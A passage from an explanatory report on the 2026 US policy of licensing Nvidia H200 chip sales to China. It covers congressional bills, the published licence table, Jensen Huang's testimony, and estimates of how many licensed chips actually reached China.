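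The seven senators were also concerned about "the appearance of corruption and insider access". They cited reports that Trump's decision followed a backroom meeting, personal lobbying by Huang, and a donation to Trump's White House ballroom. Nobody has published evidence that Nvidia bought the policy, and the administration could sincerely believe the economic and strategic reasons it gave, even if Huang persuaded Trump of them.

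The senators were right about Huang's access, though, and few companies applying for export licences get as much. In May, Trump added him to the Beijing delegation at the last minute. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that when Huang briefly left his post as chief executive in November, Trump called him twice and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

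The senators got their clearest answer on which laws allowed the government to take 25 percent. In January, Trump imposed the charge as a national security tariff on imports, though it is still unclear whether a court would accept that legal basis.

The senators also worried that sales to China would leave American startups, universities and national laboratories short of chips. The January rule partly addressed this concern with its promises about American orders and its 50 percent cap.

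### Where Republicans agreed

Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, went further than most Democrats when he and Warren wrote to Lutnick in March. They asked him to pause and review every active licence for advanced Nvidia chips and servers going to China or South-East Asia, Bloomberg Government reported. There is no sign that Lutnick agreed, and BIS seems to have kept approving licences, since the House committee dates the approvals in its records from December to May.

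In January, after Sacks attacked Mast's bill on chip exports, Mast replied on X that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but "I advise the opposite", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

Still, Republicans were reluctant to condemn Trump's decision formally. When Mast's committee considered his bill, Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a non-binding statement that H200 sales to China endangered national security. The committee rejected it on a party-line vote. Mast argued that the statement would "disregard" the bill's security conditions. The committee also did not take up a bill Meeks had introduced in December to ban H200 sales outright.

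### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast's bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would give Congress a say in chip sales similar to its say in arms sales. The bill sets two performance thresholds. Chips above the lower one would need a licence, and chips above the higher one could not go to China or other "countries of concern". Blackwell is above the higher threshold. The H200 is between the two, so BIS could still license it, but Congress could block the licence by passing a joint resolution.

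The committee approved the bill in January by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Republicans Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia voted against it. Darrell Issa, a California Republican who abstained, said Congress "is not a good regulator" and wanted its review at the start of the application process so that it would not hold up production. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* reported that the version the committee passed banned Blackwell sales for two years as part of a deal between the parties. Meeks said he would have preferred to ban H200 sales as well, but that the bill would at least delay them.

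Sacks shared a post saying the bill "handicaps Trump's ability" to position the United States against China, and called the post correct. The activist Laura Loomer and other Trump supporters also campaigned against the bill. Two Republicans on the committee accused some of these critics of being paid for their opinions.

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December, negotiators had shortened the Blackwell ban to at least 18 months and given Congress 30 days to block other licences for advanced chips. The bill had also gained a provision on Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.

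The power to block licences may be weak in the case of the H200, because the president can veto a joint resolution, and this one would be an attempt to stop his own policy. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Congress has the same problem with arms sales. In 2019, it voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

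The 42–2 vote suggests broad support for reviewing chip sales, but the vote on Amo's amendment suggests that far fewer members would support stopping the H200. The 30-day review might matter more for the information it gives Congress than for stopping sales. If members had known about New Matrix before BIS approved it, a visit to the company's office could have raised questions in time.

### The Chip Security Act

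The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March. The bill, introduced by the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, would require the Commerce Department to mandate security mechanisms for advanced chips sold abroad, so that officials can tell whether the chips have gone where they should (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). Faisal reported that by December the requirement was for either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

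One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed answer that another device cannot easily fake. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be further away than:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Using several servers narrows the area, which could reveal that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is now in Beijing. The check would be much less useful for the licensed H200s, which BIS had allowed into China, because it would be too coarse to distinguish Alibaba's data centre from a military one in the same city.

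It could also give Beijing, which had already complained about proposals for such tracking, another reason to refuse American chips.

Nvidia voluntarily took a step towards the bill's requirements. On 30 November, it said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

### Why the bills went into the defence budget

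Neither bill could easily get a vote of its own. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, largely decides what the House votes on, and in January he had not taken a position on the AI OVERWATCH Act. Supporters instead tried to attach the bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy and spending law that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

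The year before, Banks had proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and Congress dropped it from the 2026 defence law.

In July 2026, Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill for 2027 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The bill also includes the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which restricts sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Beijing objected that such controls threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

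Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in November that Congress should leave the provisions out to avoid harming the American chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt, 2026).

Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. He approved them on 3 December. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), said this was the first time he had signalled support. Party leaders in both houses had already agreed, and as of 4 December they were expected to release the final text within days. None of the three bills was law yet, because both houses still had to pass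 the text and Trump had to sign it.

If they become law, BIS can still license H200s case by case. Democrats would get a ban on chips that Trump had already said he would not sell, and a month to debate sales of the chips he was willing to allow.

### How the licence table became public

On 19 November, Mast used ECRA to publish the records, including the licence table. He could do this, and Warren and Meeks could not, because his party had a majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the law, which dates only from 2018.

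It is not quite clear how the committee made the decision. ECRA leaves the judgement about confidential material to the "full committee", as Warren and Meeks had noted in March. The committee's announcement attributes the decision to Mast's own authority and does not mention a vote. Members may still have voted, or Mast may have interpreted his powers more broadly than the two Democrats had interpreted theirs.

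Mast had political reasons to act then. A week earlier, he and two other Republican chairmen had written to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's general counsel and Kessler, asking them to appear before Congress. It was their second request to Huang and Nvidia, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). The chairmen were investigating Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, whom investigators suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. He disputes that she is a Chinese asset.

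The disclosure worked better than any of the letters. It gave the public the two main figures Coons had asked for, showed that AMD had a large part in the programme, and let outsiders compare the buyers with the Pentagon's list. But the table was six months old when Mast published it. If it had come out in May, when no chips had shipped, Congress could have argued about the licences before they had any effect.

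### The hearing of 3 December

Huang answered House investigators' questions in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Republicans complained afterwards that he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, or why it had stopped the sales (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Two days later he testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee.

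Scott opened by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" and that he would order Nvidia to preserve its records. He was concerned about smuggling, middlemen in other countries and remote access to chips. Warren wanted to know "why our government let him do that", and said Huang had lied to the public and to investors to justify selling chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Both senators were angry with Nvidia, but only Warren also criticised Trump's officials in her opening.

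Huang told Scott that "regretfully" he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was improving its safeguards. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and was now claiming to support it. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, wanted the committee to subpoena members of Nvidia's board.

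The smuggling that dominated the hearing was separate from the H200 licences. A company that smuggles chips does not apply to BIS, so stricter licensing would do little to stop it. The smuggling mattered to the licences mainly because BIS depends on Nvidia to vouch for its Chinese customers, and senators now had more reason to doubt that Nvidia knew who its customers were.

The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Warren and Kim had called for him to testify more than six months earlier, when they could not compel him to. If he appears, senators can ask him how many more chips the department plans to license.

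## Did any of the licensed chips reach China?

Some did, from the summer of 2026, but far fewer than BIS had licensed. Beijing let a few large companies bring in small batches and wanted most of the rest to stay outside the mainland. Judging by its revenue, Nvidia sold Chinese customers between 70,000 and 100,000 H200s in the quarter to 25 October. It had held licences for 579,868 chips in May. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping.

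### July: Beijing lets companies apply

On 8 July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of H200s. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), each company had to tell the government how many chips it needed and why. Officials were still deciding the total, which might be less than 200,000. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cited a separate source for the policy change and added that companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs.

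A total of 200,000 chips would be about a third of the number in Nvidia's May licences. According to Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, it would also be about half of what Beijing had reportedly approved in January for just three companies, and less than half of what Chinese companies had asked for this time. Those requests must have been to Beijing, because requests to BIS came to more than three million.

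Analysts told the South China Morning Post that the policy was probably a "middle-ground solution" that would relieve the shortage of chips for training the most advanced models and give Chinese chipmakers time to improve their own. Shi Shenchang, an export control lawyer in Shanghai, thought Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap in computing power soon. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference.

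American policy may also have contributed to Beijing's change of mind, though this is a guess. On 31 May, five weeks earlier, BIS had made clear that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences for advanced chips, which made it harder to buy Nvidia's best chips abroad. The Chinese government did not publicly confirm the new policy, and its embassy in Washington said only that China's position on American chip exports had been consistent.

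### What had shipped by mid-July?

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". He said shipments had begun, but the number was "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He did not give a figure. BIS had recorded no shipments as of 11 May, so the first chips must have left in the nine weeks before he testified.

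Kessler was talking about licences for "H200s and equivalents", which presumably include AMD's MI325X. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported that the small quantity covered both mainland China and Hong Kong. Because Hong Kong is a separate customs territory, a chip could be shipped there under a BIS licence and count as an export to China without Chinese customs letting it into the mainland. The testimony is therefore good evidence that a few chips had shipped, but weaker evidence that Beijing had admitted any of them.

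### August: about 10,000 chips each

Clearer evidence of deliveries to the mainland came on 18 August, when the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. It cited two people with knowledge of the matter. A few other Chinese technology companies could soon get similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Tencent, one of the first two known recipients, was on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

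Lenovo and other Nvidia partners had just told their Chinese customers that they could resume orders for H200 products. But China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, still had to approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, which summarises the same Financial Times report, attributes Beijing's decision to concern that the restrictions were holding back Chinese AI developers, who were trying to match American models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Some were getting close, including Moonshot with its K3 model. But most Chinese companies still depended on Nvidia's chips for training and needed more of them despite their recent success.

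### Why did most of the chips have to stay outside the mainland?

The American licences allowed Chinese companies to use their H200s in mainland China or Hong Kong, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland to support Chinese chipmakers. Regulators told companies they could send the chips to Hong Kong and use them there.

The condition is a slightly odd way to protect Huawei, because a model that ByteDance trains on H200s needs no Huawei chips, whether the H200s are in Hong Kong or Beijing. But it does keep space in mainland data centres for Chinese chips, and engineers there have to learn to work with them.

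It also restricts how many H200s a company can use, because Hong Kong has too few suitable data centres and is short of power for new ones. An H200 draws up to 700 watts. If a company could buy 100,000 and took only 10,000 into the mainland, the others would need:

90,000 × 700 W = 63 megawatts

That figure covers only the chips. The rest of the servers and the cooling would need a good deal more power, and several companies would be looking for space and power at the same time. Beijing could therefore tell a company it could buy its full American allowance, knowing that most of the chips would sit unused for some time.

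### Was the American limit 75,000 or 100,000?

According to the Financial Times, the United States had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each. In May, Reuters' sources had put the limit at 75,000 per customer. The BIS licence table supports the lower figure for that date, because Alibaba applied for 950,000 chips and was licensed to buy 75,000.

BIS may have raised the limit between May and August, or given the same companies further licences. Reuters reported in July that a ZTE subsidiary and two other companies were among the latest to get permission, so BIS was still approving sales. The Financial Times' sources may instead have been adding up licences for different parts of a group. Tencent and its subsidiaries already had approval for 150,000 chips in May, more than either limit, though some of those may have been AMD's. The 100,000 figure may also just be a round number.

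The first explanation seems the most natural, but it cannot be checked because BIS has published no figures for licences after 11 May. The question made little practical difference in August, because the 10,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent each received were 13 percent of the lower limit and 10 percent of the higher one, and Beijing was keeping the numbers down.

### How many chips did Nvidia sell?

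The best evidence of total sales comes from Nvidia's results for the quarter to 25 October. Kress, then its interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had sold $2.4 billion of "licensed Hopper data centre products" to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2 percent of Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter, $115.8 billion, and about 2 percent of its data centre revenue, $107.6 billion.

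Kress did not say how many chips this was, and the answer depends on the price:

| Assumed price per chip | Basis | Chips sold for $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $24,000 | Discount of about 10 percent for a large order | 100,000 |
| $27,000 | Price reported by Reuters | 89,000 |
| $33,750 | The same price with the 25 percent tariff passed on | 71,000 |
| $65,000 | University tender in October | 37,000 |

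The last row is a check on the others, and its price is probably far too high. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university tender on 21 October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. A university buying two cards from a reseller pays much more per card than Nvidia would receive from ByteDance for an order of 10,000. A range of 71,000 to 100,000 chips is therefore more realistic.

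Even this could overstate the number of H200s. The total may include H20s, which are also licensed Hopper products, because Kress did not break it down. Nvidia may also have sold some chips in larger systems, whose price includes other components. But the figure leaves out anything Nvidia shipped before the quarter began on 27 July, though Kessler's testimony suggests that this was very little.

If customs valued the chips at their full sale price, the government's 25 percent share would have been about $600 million.

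### How does that compare with the licences?

The figures below count different things at different dates, so a chip can appear in several rows.

| Stage | H200s | Compared with Nvidia's May licences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by Chinese companies by December 2025 | More than 2 million | Over 340% |
| Licensed by BIS for sale by Nvidia, 11 May | 579,868, if all were H200s | 100% |
| Total Beijing was considering admitting, July | Possibly under 200,000 | Under 35% |
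| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent, August | About 20,000 | 3% |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October | About 71,000 to 100,000 | 12–17% |

Since BIS continued to issue licences after May, Nvidia's autumn sales were probably a smaller share of everything it had permission to sell.

Sales had grown since the first deliveries. At $27,000 each, the 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received by mid-August would have been worth $540 million, less than 25% of Nvidia's Hopper sales to China for the quarter, and some of them may have arrived before the quarter began. In early November, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the past few months. It would take seven to ten such companies to account for the whole estimate.

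That is possible, but Nvidia may also have sold some of the chips for use in Hong Kong. Its figure for sales to China includes Hong Kong, so Chinese customs could have admitted far fewer chips than Nvidia sold.

Either way, the quantity was small for Nvidia. In less than two days, the company makes chips with as much computing power as 100,000 H200s, according to Epoch AI's estimate of its 2026 output. The quantity mattered more to the buyers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server. Resellers probably couldn't have asked so much if Beijing had let in enough chips to meet demand.

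### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

The same Reuters report, from early November, cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let in some chips in the preceding months but had not approved large-scale imports. Three people said small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes, but did not say how many chips. Nvidia, the Chinese ministries and the companies Reuters contacted did not comment.

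If the figure is right, Hong Kong held more H200s than BIS had licensed Nvidia to sell by May. But Nvidia cannot have counted most of them as sold, because at $27,000 each they would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times its Hopper sales to China in the quarter.

Many of them may be chips that Nvidia still owned. In August, the Financial Times had reported that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s it had intended mainly for China. Nvidia could have moved that stock to Hong Kong, ready in case Beijing changed its mind.

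It would have been an expensive gamble, though, because Nvidia would first have had to pay the non-refundable tariff, which on 600,000 chips could come to about $4 billion. Kessler also said in July that exports to Hong Kong and the mainland together were trivial, so nearly all the chips would have had to arrive in under four months.

The figure could still be right. BIS could have licensed many more chips after May, and Nvidia may have expected the July opening to lead to larger approvals. But two anonymous sources are weak evidence for a number that is so hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales and the American licences. The sources may have counted chips that were due to pass through Hong Kong, or chips that were not all there at once. The report's other claim, that Beijing was still refusing large-scale imports, fits the rest of the evidence much better.

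### November: Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November, Kress told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She added that Nvidia had left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

Nvidia had also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the autumn quarter, and then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products in China. The statement that shipments had stopped was new. A lack of American permission does not seem to have been the problem. In *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, Betz (2026) reported that the halt came despite the government's approval of the exports, and no one has reported that BIS withdrew the licences.

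The simplest explanation is that Nvidia had delivered the small batches Beijing was willing to accept and had no approval for more. Reuters had reported less than two weeks earlier that Beijing was withholding permission for large imports. In that case, Nvidia had little reason to pay the tariff on more chips.

But Nvidia was also under heavy pressure at home. Huang had resigned the week before, after reports about his personal conduct, including his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia set up a board committee on national security, export controls and trade risk the day Kress announced the halt. Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips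 to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The board may have decided that 2 percent of revenue did not justify another fight with Congress.

Jones's remark could equally refer to Beijing's security concerns or Washington's, and he did not say that the board had ordered the halt. The timing suggests a connection with Huang's departure but does not prove one.

The new American rule on remote access to chips is a less likely cause. BIS issued it only on 16 November, the day before Kress spoke, and it dealt mainly with data centres outside China. It could have made Beijing less willing to approve American chips, but that would have taken longer than a day.

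### Where did things stand in early December?

Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November and testified to the Senate on 3 December. But as of 5 December, Nvidia had not announced that it was resuming H200 shipments, and Beijing had not announced any larger import approvals. Companies that had already received their chips could presumably keep using them.

The halt did not cover everything Nvidia sells in China. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. At list prices, those orders were worth more than $35 billion, over 14 times Nvidia's Hopper sales to China in the autumn quarter. They may not all be filled, since Chinese companies had also ordered more than two million H200s before Beijing began to restrict them. But the orders suggest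 that the companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, even weaker ones.

Nvidia could in principle start shipping the H200 again under the licences it already has. The National Development and Reform Commission would have to approve each purchase, and BIS could still refuse individual orders.
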